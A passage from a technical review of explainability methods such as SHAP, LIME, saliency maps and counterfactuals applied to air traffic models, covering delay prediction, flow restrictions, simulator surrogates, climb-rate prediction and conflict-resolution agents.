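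The researchers removed flights from the model's data if they considered the delays unpredictable, such as those caused by technical faults, so the explanation for a flight can't list a technical fault as a factor. They also discarded many flights with small delays to make the model better at predicting large ones, which made the average delay in the remaining data higher than in normal traffic. An analyst computing SHAP values should take the baseline from a sample of normal traffic, because a baseline from the filtered data would make the contributions of the factors behind a late departure look smaller than they are.

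### Testing SHAP against an interpretable model

Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, tested explanations of a delay model by comparing them with an interpretable model. The interpretable model uses case-based reasoning (CBR), which predicts a flight's delay from similar past flights. Their version averages the delays of the three most similar records. Each of the 42 inputs has a fixed weight in the measure of similarity, so a user can inspect the weights and the three records behind a prediction.

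The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 5.9 million EUROCONTROL records from May to August 2019. They tested it on 158,147 records from the first five days of September and October, where its mean absolute error was 9.22 minutes. They then used XGBoost's global importance scores as the weights for CBR. They had expected XGBoost to be the accurate model and CBR the more readable one, but CBR also had the lower error, at 5.88 minutes. Its predictions were within five minutes of the actual delay for 64% of the records, compared with 38% for XGBoost.

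It is doubtful that CBR was more accurate. The researchers tested it by predicting each record from all the others. In this kind of data, each record is a message about a flight, and one flight can produce many messages. The three most similar records may therefore have been other messages about the same flight, which would have given CBR the answer. The paper describes no step to prevent this.

Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless used CBR as the yardstick for SHAP and LIME explanations of the XGBoost model. They ran two tests.

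The first test was whether the attributions, added to their starting value, reproduced XGBoost's prediction. For SHAP, the average difference was 0.0000033 minutes. For LIME, it was 8.62 minutes, almost as large as XGBoost's error in predicting delays.

The second was whether the methods ranked the inputs in the same order as CBR. CBR does not produce attributions, so the researchers constructed them by multiplying each input's value by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to CBR's prediction:

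φⱼ = xⱼwⱼ × ŷ / Σ xₖwₖ

Here xⱼ is the value of input j, wⱼ is its weight, ŷ is CBR's prediction, and the sum runs over all the inputs. The researchers scored how well the rankings agreed, counting the top places most, with 1 as a perfect score. SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME 0.82. On the 67,495 records with the most accurate predictions, SHAP scored 0.82 and LIME 0.77. SHAP was nearly perfect on the first test but had little or no advantage on the second.

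These results are compatible because the first test checks only the total. In the Lisbon explanation, swapping the 11 minutes attributed to the aircraft with the 5 attributed to the slot would give the wrong reasons but the same total of 26. The study used KernelSHAP, which matches the total by design, so the tiny measured difference is what one would expect from rounding.

The second test has a different problem, which is that the yardstick and SHAP measure different things. This shows up even with the readable formula from the Lisbon example. Take a flight whose aircraft is 5 minutes late and whose slot delay is 6 minutes. The formula predicts 3 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 10 minutes. If the network averages are 5 minutes for the aircraft and 2 for the slot, the two methods give:

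| Method | Starting value | Late aircraft | Slot delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Value × weight, rescaled | 0 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 10 |

Both rows add up to the prediction, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. SHAP gives the aircraft zero because its lateness is exactly average, while the other method counts all 5 minutes.

The study's benchmark had further weaknesses. XGBoost's importance scores show how much an input matters but not whether it raises or lowers the delay. A long turnaround normally reduces delay, yet this formula would give a longer one a larger share of the predicted delay. CBR was also a different model from the one SHAP was explaining. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this last point and question whether their rescaled version of CBR is a valid benchmark. They conclude that their results can't establish that any of the attributions are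 valid. The study therefore shows that a matching total is poor evidence for an explanation, but it doesn't show that SHAP's attributions were wrong.

*Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025), which involved several of the same researchers, again compared SHAP and LIME with CBR, using 180,000 artificial records generated from real flight data. The average ranking scores were 0.852 for SHAP and 0.844 for LIME. The difference is small, and the benchmark's weights still came from XGBoost.

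Another test is more informative because it checks the explanations against the XGBoost model itself. The researchers multiplied one input at a time by factors of two to six and recorded how much the prediction changed. Changing the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest moved the prediction by 27.0% on average, compared with 16.0% for the five it ranked lowest. For LIME, the figures were 20.8% and 18.2%. SHAP was therefore better at separating influential inputs from the rest, although multiplying an input by six can produce a flight unlike any real one.

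### What an airline or airport can do with an attribution

Dispatchers can use an explanation to decide which information to check. If most of a predicted delay comes from a short turnaround, the dispatcher should check the inbound aircraft's latest arrival estimate before acting, because an error in that estimate directly affects the prediction. If most of the delay comes from a thunderstorm, the dispatcher should check the latest forecast. Knock-on was trained on observed weather but uses forecasts to predict delays, so it treats a forecast storm as if it will happen.

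A dispatcher may also have information that is missing from the model's inputs. If the airline has just assigned a spare aircraft, a prediction based mainly on the original aircraft's lateness is out of date. The dispatcher should rerun the model with the new aircraft instead of subtracting the lateness attribution from the prediction by hand. For the fuel decision, the predicted range of delays matters more than the attributions because it shows how likely the flight is to need the extra fuel.

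Airports can use attributions to decide whom to alert about a predicted delay. They can alert whoever assigns stands and ground crews if the delay is attributed to a late aircraft, or the de-icing team if it is attributed to snow. Attributions collected over a season can also help identify connections between flights where a short turnaround repeatedly adds to the predicted delay. Planners could then work out what a longer turnaround would cost.

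There is little evidence yet that predictions change decisions. Airlines, airports and air traffic control organisations had access to the EUROCONTROL system during an eight-month live trial, and six of them answered a survey. All six considered its predictions better than those they already had, but none had made an operational decision based on them.

### Mistaking an attribution for a cause

The hour of day is among the most important inputs to Knock-on. Delays build up over the day as aircraft fly one leg after another, so the hour can be important to a model even if departing in the evening does not itself cause delay.

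A feature's attribution can change with the other data the model receives, even when the flights and the reasons for their delays stay the same. For example, a network might have equal numbers of flights at 08:00 and 20:00. Aircraft arrive an average of 2 minutes late for the morning flights and 14 minutes late for the evening flights, and every minute carries over to the next departure. A model given only the hour predicts delays of 2 and 14 minutes. Its baseline is the average, 8 minutes, so the hour gets an attribution of +6 minutes for an evening flight. If the model also receives each aircraft's lateness, it can predict every delay exactly without using the hour, and the hour's attribution falls to zero.

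A planner who read the 6 minutes as a causal effect might move the 20:00 flight to 19:00 to avoid the evening. The aircraft would still arrive at the same time but have an hour less on the ground, so the flight's delay against its new schedule would probably be longer. Moving it to 21:00 could reduce the delay, even though a model that uses only the hour might predict an increase.

The same mistake is possible with the departure airport and the airline, which both rank high in Knock-on. An airline's name can stand for tight schedules, the airports it uses or the number of ground staff it has. The airline can't tell from an attribution of 4 minutes to its name which of these to change. Available turnaround time is closer to a real cause, since an aircraft can't leave before its crew and ground staff have prepared it. But we know this from how airports work, and the SHAP value doesn't prove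 it.

Better data removes only some of the ambiguity. Dalmau and colleagues trained their model on observed weather rather than forecasts, partly so that it would learn the effect of the storm itself, without forecasting errors. But if storms tend to come in the afternoon, when aircraft are already running late, the model can still attribute delay that began that morning to the storm.

An airline could test whether longer turnarounds reduce delay by adding ten minutes to a randomly chosen half of its tightest turnarounds for a season. Attributions would help it choose which turnarounds to include in the trial. The difference in actual delay between the two halves would measure the effect, which the airline could weigh against the cost of keeping aircraft on the ground for longer.

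## Explaining flow management predictions

Flow restrictions caused 3,086,222 minutes of delay in Europe in June 2026, or about three minutes per flight, according to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026). Unlike the length of a turnaround, a restriction is a decision made by people. A model trained on past restrictions learns which conditions usually accompany that decision. Its attributions can therefore be accurate without giving a flow manager's reason for restricting a sector.

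### Where models enter the decision

The process has four steps: forecast the demand in a sector, compare it with capacity, decide on a restriction, and allot the delay.

Demand forecasts start before airlines file flight plans, when EUROCONTROL's PREDICT software estimates routes from past flights. Later, software calculates a trajectory for each flight and counts the flights expected in each sector. A model can improve part of this calculation, such as the estimate of an aircraft's climb rate.

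There are two common ways to count demand. The monitoring values described earlier count flights entering a sector per hour. *ASPaeroFlow* (2026), which presents a method for planning delays, reroutes and sector changes together, counts the aircraft inside a sector at a given moment. If 40 aircraft enter per hour, the sector holds 4 on average when each stays for 6 minutes and 8 when each stays for 12. Crossing time can therefore be a major factor in predicting the number of aircraft inside a sector while having little effect on the number entering per hour.

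Capacity also changes. In an example from *ASPaeroFlow*, splitting one sector raises the combined capacity of a small airspace from 5 aircraft to 6. A split like this can remove a predicted overload without any change in traffic.

When the forecasts of demand and capacity are plain counts, subtraction is enough to explain an overload. Suppose two controllers are absent on the Friday of the Lisbon flight, so the centre can't split the sector over western France as it usually does (the numbers are invented):

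| Flights per hour | Usual Friday | This Friday | Effect on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 42 | 44 | +2 |
| Capacity | 48 | 40 | +8 |
| Excess (demand minus capacity) | −6 | 4 | +10 |

Staffing accounts for 8 of the 10 and traffic for the other 2. The flow manager can list the extra flights that account for those 2 without computing SHAP values.

Attribution is useful when a model produces one of the forecasts used in flow management. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) describes a model that predicts the capacity of 30 major US airports from weather data. An optimisation program then uses the predicted range of capacities to reschedule flights. SHAP values for the model could show how much the wind lowers an airport's predicted capacity. They couldn't show why the program delayed one flight instead of another, because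 that choice also depends on the other flights and on what the program minimises.

The last step allots delay by the slot rule described earlier, so the list of flights holding the earlier slots fully explains the Lisbon flight's 16-minute delay. That list doesn't exist the day before, so an airline that wants to plan ahead needs a prediction.

### Predicting restrictions the day before

*Prediction of ATFM impact for individual flights* (Mas-Pujol and Delgado, 2024) describes a system built to give airlines this prediction. The study used data on about 200,000 flights that one European airline operated in 2018, a third of which had a restriction. Four models predict whether a flight will have a restriction, whether the restriction will protect an airport or a block of airspace, whether the delay will be zero, and how long any delay will be.

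The location of a restriction matters to the airline because a different route can avoid busy airspace but not a busy destination. About 31% of the restricted flights had zero delay, but their restrictions still matter because each flight has a slot and must take off between 5 minutes before and 10 minutes after its calculated time. If it misses that window, the next free slot may be much later.

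The inputs cover the time and date, the size of both airports and whether the airline uses them as hubs, expected traffic at the airports and in the busiest sector on the route, and the weather forecast for both airports. All are available 24 hours before departure. The researchers left out airport names to keep the models general. They used random forests for every model and added a small neural network to the last one to estimate how far off its prediction might be.

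| Prediction | Measure | Time and airport data only | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction or none | Accuracy | 71% | 82% |
| Airport or airspace | Accuracy | 78% | 87% |
| Zero delay or some | Accuracy | 59% | 68% |
| Minutes of delay | Average error | 12.4 | 9.6 |

The precision and recall reported for the model in the third row suggest that the two classes counted equally in the test. If so, its 68% should be compared with the 50% that always answering "some delay" would score, although that answer would be right for 69% of restricted flights.

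The average error of 9.6 minutes in the last row may not be much better than guessing. Among restricted flights with some delay, about two-thirds were delayed by between 5 and 20 minutes, and a constant guess of 12 minutes would be within 8 minutes of all of those delays. An analyst should compare the model with a constant guess before spending time on its SHAP values.

### What the SHAP values show about restrictions

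For the first model, the most important inputs include the size of the arrival airport, the wind, expected traffic in the busiest sector, the weekday and the hour. The size of the arrival airport also matters most for predicting the location of the restriction. In the zero-delay model, the inputs' average SHAP values reach only about 0.05, against 0.1 in the first two models. Mas-Pujol and Delgado connect this with the model's low accuracy. Small SHAP values are a useful warning sign here, although large ones would not have shown that the model was accurate.

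Departure hour ranks first among the features in the model that predicts the length of the delay. The researchers interpret its SHAP values as showing that most restrictions with a delay occur in the morning. But they trained this model only on flights that had a delay, so its SHAP values can show that morning delays are longer, but not how often delays occur. Evidence of frequency would have to come from the first and third models or from a simple count.

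They also conclude that the SHAP analysis "proved a realistic behaviour". The rankings are plausible, but an input can be a proxy for something else, as the airline's name can be in a delay model. One of the leading inputs is geopotential, a measure of height in the atmosphere that changes with the weather. The researchers link it to airport altitude. Since the models aren't given airport names, geopotential may partly indicate which airport a flight uses. If so, an airline would be wrong to read geopotential's attribution as a weather effect.

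Staffing is even harder to account for, because no input describes it. The data include restrictions imposed for every reason, so some may be due to a shortage of controllers. If a centre is short of staff at weekends, the model can only learn that weekends bring restrictions, and SHAP will attribute the prediction to the day of the week. En-route delay in Europe rose by 104% in 2018 while traffic rose by 3.8%. This suggests that capacity matters a great deal, though some of the increase may have occurred because delay grows quickly once a sector is nearly full.

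To show how much weather, traffic and staffing each contribute to a predicted restriction, a developer would need to include the planned number of open sectors or the staff roster as an input. The developer could then add up the SHAP values within each group, keeping their signs. If wind adds 4 percentage points to a flight's probability of a restriction and good visibility subtracts 3, the weather adds 1 in total. Adding the absolute values would give 7. The same grouping would suit ISOBAR, a EUROCONTROL flow prediction tool, because it takes weather, demand and airspace data as inputs (Cramet, 2024, *AI for the Aviation Network*).

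The inputs should also match what flow managers knew when they made the decision. An earlier version of the restriction models used actual traffic and weather instead of forecasts. It was better at predicting whether a flight would have a restriction (88% accuracy, compared with 82%) but worse at predicting the location (84%, compared with 87%). Mas-Pujol and Delgado argue that forecasts are more suitable because the people who imposed the restrictions had only forecasts. The 88% result doesn't support their argument, but a model that uses later information can produce explanations that no flow manager could have given at the time.

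### What the airline sees

The display proposed for airline staff shows the probability of a restriction, its likely location and the expected delay. Green marks a confident prediction, and red marks an uncertain one, meaning a probability between 25% and 75%. The researchers used SHAP to examine the models, but the display they describe doesn't show SHAP values.

It does let staff try out changes to a flight plan. In one example, a morning flight to Paris Orly is likely to meet an airspace restriction, with about an even chance of zero delay and an expected delay of 5 minutes if it is delayed. On another route through less busy sectors, the models still predict a restriction, but probably with zero delay. This is close to the counterfactual explanation an airline needs, because it compares two flight plans the airline could file.

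However, the comparison changes only one flight, so it doesn't account for the congestion that would result if twenty airlines chose the same quiet route. The training data also record delays after airlines had responded to restrictions, such as by rerouting. If an airline moved the worst-affected flights off a route, that route may look less prone to delay than it was.

### Explaining a simulator through an approximation

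Researchers test flow management rules, such as whether airlines may trade slots with each other, in simulators before anyone tries them with real traffic. Mercury, a simulator developed at the University of Westminster, follows flights and passengers through a day of operations, with separate programs acting as airlines, airports and the Network Manager. Its runs take too long for an analyst to try every combination of settings.

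In 2022, Riis, Antunes and colleagues, in *Explainable Metamodels for ATM Performance Assessment*, trained an XGBoost model to imitate Mercury and explained the imitation with SHAP. They ran 50,000 simulations to build it and another 10,000 to test it, using traffic at Paris Charles de Gaulle on 12 September 2014. Each simulation used different values for seven inputs:

- the price of fuel
- the method for reassigning slots during a restriction
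- the distance from the airport at which software starts to put arrivals in sequence
- the uncertainty in cruise speed
- the turnaround time
- the minimum time passengers need to change flights
- the share of passengers who claim compensation

The first case study tested methods for reassigning slots, with passengers' arrival delay as the output. The surrogate model's typical error was 21% of the error from always predicting the average. Connection time had the largest SHAP values, followed by turnaround time, and the reassignment method had the smallest.

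A SHAP ranking depends on the range over which each input varies. The simulations varied connection and turnaround times from zero to ten times their normal values, and the upper end of that range produces enormous delays, far beyond those of an ordinary day. The slot method's low ranking beside these inputs therefore does not show that slot trading hardly matters. Someone deciding whether to allow slot trading should hold the other inputs near their normal values and compare the slot methods directly.

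The average over all passengers also hid two opposite effects, which Riis and colleagues found by building separate imitations for passengers with and without connections. Longer turnarounds increased delay for passengers without connections but reduced it for connecting passengers when connection times were long, perhaps because an onward flight that leaves late is easier to catch.

The second case study concerned software that slows down arriving flights while they are still cruising, so that they spend less time circling near the airport. The output was the delay that flights were expected to absorb by slowing down. The most influential input was the distance at which sequencing starts. Extending it from 100 to 400 nautical miles increased the absorbed delay, but extending it further made no difference. A simple plot of the simulations showed the same trend. SHAP also showed that the other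 inputs barely changed this trend, which makes the 400-nautical-mile limit more likely to hold in other conditions.

Fuel price changed the absorbed delay by at most about 0.02 minutes (just over a second), while the typical error of the model imitating Mercury was 0.094 minutes (nearly six seconds), so this attribution is uncertain. The effect may still be real, because averaging over thousands of runs can reveal differences smaller than the error in a single run. Running Mercury itself at two fuel prices would test this.

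SHAP explains the model that imitates Mercury, so its explanations apply to Mercury only as far as the imitation is accurate. Mercury in turn simplifies real traffic. It doesn't model sectors or controllers' instructions, so no explanation of its output could attribute a delay to an overloaded sector.

In a follow-up, *Explainable active learning metamodeling for simulations* (2024), Riis, Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a simulator with a model replaces one black box with another. Their new model selects which simulation to run next, so it needs far fewer of them. There were no true values to check its SHAP values against, so the researchers compared them with those of an XGBoost model trained on 50,000 simulations, a test that would miss any error the two models share.

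Computing SHAP values on the simulator would be a more direct check. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so filling in the missing inputs from 100 background cases would take 12,800 simulations per explanation. That is too many for routine use, but the 50,000 simulations in the first study would have been enough for three explanations.

### EUROCONTROL's climb-rate model

Errors in the predicted number of flights in a sector often come from errors in predicted climb rates. An aircraft forecast to climb at 2,000 feet per minute should take 10 minutes to get from 10,000 to 30,000 feet. If it climbs at 1,600 feet per minute instead, it takes 12.5 minutes and, flying at 7 nautical miles per minute, reaches 30,000 feet more than 17 nautical miles further on. It may then enter the upper sector later than forecast, or fly through a lower sector that the forecast left out. Climb rates are hard to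 predict hours ahead, partly because take-off weight is still unknown.

EASA's 2024 concept paper describes a neural network that EUROCONTROL developed to predict climb and descent rates. The data consisted of about 370 million samples from flights between January 2018 and September 2020. The network has ten inputs, including the aircraft's type and registration, the coordinates of both airports, the existing estimate of the climb rate, and the airline.

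The developers started with about 40 candidate inputs and ranked them by permutation importance, which took several days on a graphics processor. Height came first and the existing estimate second. The ranking probably understates the importance of the departure airport, because the airport appeared in several forms, such as its name, its coordinates and the point where the climb began. When the developers shuffled the values of one, the network could still get the same information from the others. Shuffling them all together would have measured the airport's importance properly.

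To test the network, EUROCONTROL replayed three past days of traffic with the old and new calculations:

| Day | Average improvement | Improvement in the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| 18 December 2020 | 4.6% | 8.5% |

The concept paper gives no unit for the underlying measure, so these percentages can't be converted into a number of false overload warnings avoided. Only the December day falls outside the period of the training data, and it shows the smallest improvement. Three days are too few to tell whether the network does worse on new traffic, but a fair test would use only days after the training period. The developers had also not yet tested the network on airports and aircraft types absent from its training data.

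It is unclear whether the network is in service. EUROCONTROL's safety assessment of the change, *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021), described the network as exploratory and left its introduction to a later decision. According to the concept paper, the developers had delivered the software to the flow management system, but the paper's security assessment treats the software as non-operational.

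The permutation ranking is the only explanation of the network in the concept paper, and it served the developers. A flow manager would see only the resulting traffic count, and a list of inputs to the climb rate would be little help to someone who doubts a forecast overload. Since the old calculation is still available as a fallback, the software could run both and list the flights that enter the sector under only one of them. The flow manager could check those few flights against experience. An analyst could compute SHAP values for any that still looked wrong, which would take about 100,000 runs of the network per flight (1,024 combinations of ten inputs, with 100 background flights). Doing so for every trajectory would be impractical, because EUROCONTROL's systems calculate roughly 300 million of them a day.

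## Explaining conflict detection and resolution

Conflict detection means predicting that two aircraft will come too close, and conflict resolution means choosing a clearance that keeps them apart. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the tools in service predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them. The paper describes ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype, as the closest any system has come to automating that decision. ARGOS uses rules of thumb rather than machine learning and is not yet in operation.

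A controller who doubts a detection wants to know which aircraft are involved, how close they will get and when. A resolution is harder to explain because several clearances usually work. *AI-Based Conflict Detection and Decision Support in Air Traffic Control* (Aoulad hadj, Mansouri and Qbadou) lists changes of speed, altitude and direction. A controller who would have changed the altitude will want to know why the software proposes a turn.

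### One encounter, explained two ways

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles per minute. Aircraft 1 starts at (0, 0) and flies east. Aircraft 2 starts at (40, −44), meaning 40 miles further east and 44 miles further south, and flies north. After t minutes they are at (8t, 0) and (40, 8t − 44), so the distance between them is

√[ (40 − 8t)² + (8t − 44)² ]

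This is smallest when 8t is 42, halfway between 40 and 44, which happens after 5.25 minutes. Each bracket is then 2 miles in size, and the aircraft are √8 = 2.83 miles apart. They are less than 5 miles apart for about 44 seconds, so this is a conflict.

Aircraft 1 reaches the crossing point 30 seconds before aircraft 2. If aircraft 2 had started d miles south of that point, with d greater than 40, the smallest gap would have been (d − 40)/√2 miles. For a gap of 5 miles, d would have to be 47.07, about 3.1 miles further back than where aircraft 2 started.

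This counterfactual tells the controller that aircraft 2 is already going to pass behind aircraft 1 and only needs to arrive about 23 seconds later. Nobody can move an aircraft back 3 miles, but the same geometry shows what different clearances would do:

| Change to aircraft 2 at the start | Smallest gap (miles) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Slow down from 480 to 446 knots | 5.0 |
| Turn 5° left | 5.4 |
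| Turn 5° right | 0.2 |

These figures assume that the aircraft responds immediately. If the controller waits two and a half minutes, aircraft 2 has to slow by 63 knots instead of 34, so a counterfactual for a conflict alert soon goes out of date.

The smallest change that removes the conflict leaves no margin. Slowing to 446 knots gives exactly 5 miles of separation, so flying slightly faster would break the minimum. Carvell and colleagues describe how British trainee controllers learn to give clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. Putting aircraft 2 on a level 1,000 feet lower in good time would do this whatever speeds the two flew at, as long as both held their levels. A useful display would therefore show the margin for each option as well as the smallest change.

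Suppose a neural network predicts the smallest gap for this encounter perfectly, and an analyst explains its output with SHAP by comparing the encounter with a single reference case. In the reference case, aircraft 2 starts 50 miles south and flies 10° to the left of north at the same speed, and the aircraft would pass 12.59 miles apart.

| Input for aircraft 2 | This encounter | Reference case | SHAP value (miles) |
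|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance south | 44 miles | 50 miles | −4.42 |
| Heading | North | 10° left of north | −5.34 |
| Speed | 480 knots | 480 knots | 0 |

The values add up, since 12.59 − 4.42 − 5.34 = 2.83. Speed gets zero because it is the same in both cases, even though slowing down would resolve the conflict. Heading gets the largest value, but the list doesn't show that a small left turn removes the conflict while a small right turn nearly causes a collision. A different reference case could change all three values, even if the aircraft and the solution stayed the same.

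The list would be more useful to a developer. If the network had missed this conflict and heading had an attribution near zero, the developer could check whether the heading data were missing or out of date.

When aircraft are in level flight at steady speeds, arithmetic can detect conflicts without machine learning. A learned model is more useful when an aircraft is climbing and its climb rate is uncertain. The controller could then see that a conflict will occur only if the aircraft climbs at less than, for example, 1,600 feet per minute. SHAP values could show an engineer which inputs led the model to predict a slow climb.

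A solution space diagram shows many counterfactuals at once by marking the combinations of heading and speed that would lead to a conflict and leaving the safe ones visible. Monteiro Nunes, Borst and colleagues use these diagrams as the input to a learned model in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*. A saliency map for that model would at least highlight parts of a picture that a controller can read.

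### Predicting incidents is a different task

*Explanation of Machine-Learning Solutions in Air-Traffic Management* (Xie, Pongsakornsathien and colleagues, 2021) was among the first studies to use SHAP and LIME in this field. Its model uses the weather to predict whether an incident or accident will occur. It doesn't detect conflicts, although Aoulad hadj and colleagues list the study under detection accuracy.

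The study combined Australian daily weather observations with the national database of aviation occurrences. The weather data include the month and 19 readings for each day, such as rainfall, the strongest gust, and the wind, cloud and pressure at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. The study trained an XGBoost model on these data and used SHAP and LIME to explain individual predictions.

In one study, researchers judged LIME's explanations to be less stable than SHAP's. SHAP made it easier to compare inputs but took longer to compute, though this is less of a problem with today's algorithms for tree-based models. The researchers also proposed a display with three modes. It would show nothing while the predicted risk was below a safety threshold, prompt the controller when the risk exceeded it, and make the details available at any time.

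Such explanations have limited use in an encounter like the one above. The weather readings are the same for every pair of aircraft in the area that day, so an attribution to wind can't help a controller identify aircraft 2 or choose a turn. At most, it could support a general precaution such as leaving larger gaps. A system running in the morning would also need a forecast in place of the 3 p.m. readings. The listed inputs also don't include the number of flights, so if more incidents happen in busy months because more aircraft are flying, some of the attribution to month will reflect traffic.

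### Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent

Mehmeti's study of reinforcement learning, first published as a conference chapter in 2025, explains a program that chooses actions. The study has only one aircraft, so there are no conflicts between aircraft. The aircraft has to cross a square of airspace 40 miles wide without entering a central no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles.

At each step the program turns the aircraft 5° left, turns it 5° right or holds its heading. In training, it loses 200 points for entering the zone and 50 for touching the edge, and gains up to 200 for leaving close to the target. A neural network with two hidden layers estimates each action's total future reward, known as its Q-value, and the program takes the action with the highest Q-value. The network's six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates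 of the zone's centre.

The explanation is a saliency map, here a bar chart of how steeply the highest Q-value changes with each input. Mehmeti presents maps from one sample flight of about 315 steps. The saliency of the zone's coordinates peaks from steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passes the zone, and the distance from the target dominates after that. Mehmeti interprets this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

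The slope of the highest Q-value doesn't show why the program chose one action over another. Suppose the Q-values are 50 for a left turn and 45 for holding the heading. Moving the aircraft a mile closer to the target adds 10 to both, so the distance has a large saliency even though the program still turns left. Moving the zone a mile lowers the left turn to 47 and raises holding to 48. The zone's saliency is only 3, yet moving it changed the decision. Explaining the difference between the two Q-values would have shown the zone's effect on the decision.

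The zone's coordinates are also a problem, because in the experiment as described the zone is always at the centre of the square. If it never moved during training, the network could not learn how its position affects the reward. The saliency would then show how the network responds to changes it has never encountered, which is poor evidence that it has learned to avoid the zone. A better test would be to train the network with the zone in different places and check whether the flight path changes sensibly.

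Mehmeti evaluates the method only by interpreting the maps from the sample flight. The study reports no trial with controllers and no test of whether the maps match the network's behaviour. Mehmeti calls the method preliminary and plans to add counterfactuals and break the reward down into its parts.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, had already built such a breakdown into an agent for resolving conflicts between aircraft that choose their own routes. It learns separate Q-values for safety and for efficiency, meaning progress towards the destination. In the encounter above, the scores for aircraft 2 might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the example simply adds the two scores):

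| Action | Safety | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 5° left | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Hold heading | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Turn 5° right | −90 | −3 | −93 |

The table shows that the agent gives up 3 points of efficiency to gain 38 points of safety when it turns left instead of holding its heading. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, separating the scores also improved performance. But a safety score of −40 doesn't identify the other aircraft, and it is the network's estimate, which can be wrong.

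Studies are starting to compare methods more directly. In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) applies SHAP, saliency maps and action heatmaps to conflict-resolution agents in BlueSky-Gym, a set of simulated air traffic tasks. An action heatmap shows which action an agent would take across a range of situations, so it could show where the agent switches from turning left to turning right, which a single saliency map can't show.

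### Why a sequence of actions is harder to explain

When an agent turns an aircraft, it changes the situation in which it makes its next decision, whereas a delay prediction doesn't change the flight data it was based on. Suppose an agent turns aircraft 2 left at the start and decides two minutes later to hold the new heading. SHAP values might attribute the later decision to the aircraft being far enough apart, without showing that the earlier turn separated them. Knock-on's explanation has the same gap, because it can attribute a delay to a short turnaround without showing what shortened it.

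It is also less clear what to explain. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and the prediction of the outcome. For behaviour, v(S) in the Shapley formula is the probability of choosing an action when only the inputs in S are known. For the outcome, it is the total reward the agent can expect if it makes one decision knowing only those inputs and then acts on full information. For the prediction, it is the estimate of that total reward.

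An input can strongly affect an agent's behaviour but barely affect the outcome. Suppose the agent makes one decision without knowing aircraft 2's heading, five minutes before the conflict. It may hold course instead of turning, so the heading matters for its behaviour. If it can turn a few seconds later and do almost as well, the heading has little effect on the outcome. With only a minute left, the same missing heading could lead to a loss of separation. An explanation that gives the importance of "heading" therefore has to specify whether it measures the effect on behaviour or on the outcome.

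Some reasons for an action aren't inputs. The agent usually learns to maximise a discounted total,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a penalty 300 steps away counts for only about 5% of its full size. An agent that turns late may do so because of this setting, and no list of input attributions would show it.

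Computation is another obstacle. With six inputs and 100 background cases, explaining a single prediction takes 6,400 runs of the model. Explaining an outcome requires a simulated flight in place of each run. At 315 steps per flight, explaining one decision takes about 2 million steps.

The background cases also depend on the agent, because its actions lead to them. If developers retrain it to keep aircraft further apart, it will encounter different situations. The attributions for an old encounter may then change even if the agent still chooses the same clearance.

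Beechey and Şimşek reduce the computation needed by training another neural network to produce the Shapley values for any situation directly. They prove that this can give exact values if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. Neither condition is certain in practice, so the analyst should compare a sample of the network's explanations with slower calculations.

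Another option is to imitate the agent with a simpler model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two studies that compared SHAP with linear model trees, which are decision trees with a linear formula at the end of each branch. In both studies, the trees produced explanations faster than SHAP. As with the imitation of the Mercury simulator, though, such a tree explains the agent only where their outputs match.

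### Mallard: the plan as the explanation

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that uses rules based on controllers' expertise and tests each solution in a simulator. Its plans and the record of its choices explain why it chose a clearance, so it needs no separate explanation method.

Mallard works only in airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so the outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft must stay within 1 mile of their lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in opposite outer lanes. Mallard can therefore choose from a few lanes and levels instead of considering every possible heading.

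Every few seconds, Mallard goes through the following steps:

1. It makes an efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector or due to enter within 15 minutes, ignoring possible conflicts.
2. It simulates the next hour, including variations in the wind and late responses by pilots. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed and the aircraft flew on for 15 minutes without instructions.
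3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing, descending or level, the angle between their paths, and which is faster.
4. It finds the part of each plan responsible for the conflict and replaces it with the highest-ranked strategy for that type of conflict.
5. It simulates the whole sector again. If the change causes another conflict, it tries to resolve that one too, making up to three changes in a row before it goes back and tries a different strategy.

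The search ends with the first plan that keeps every aircraft safely separated. If there is none, the program moves the aircraft to free levels and alerts the controller.

Kent and colleagues use "causal attribution" to mean finding the part of a plan responsible for a conflict. Their method traces the plan back to the instruction in force when the conflict occurs, such as "stay on the centre lane". It is unrelated to SHAP and doesn't calculate a number for each input.

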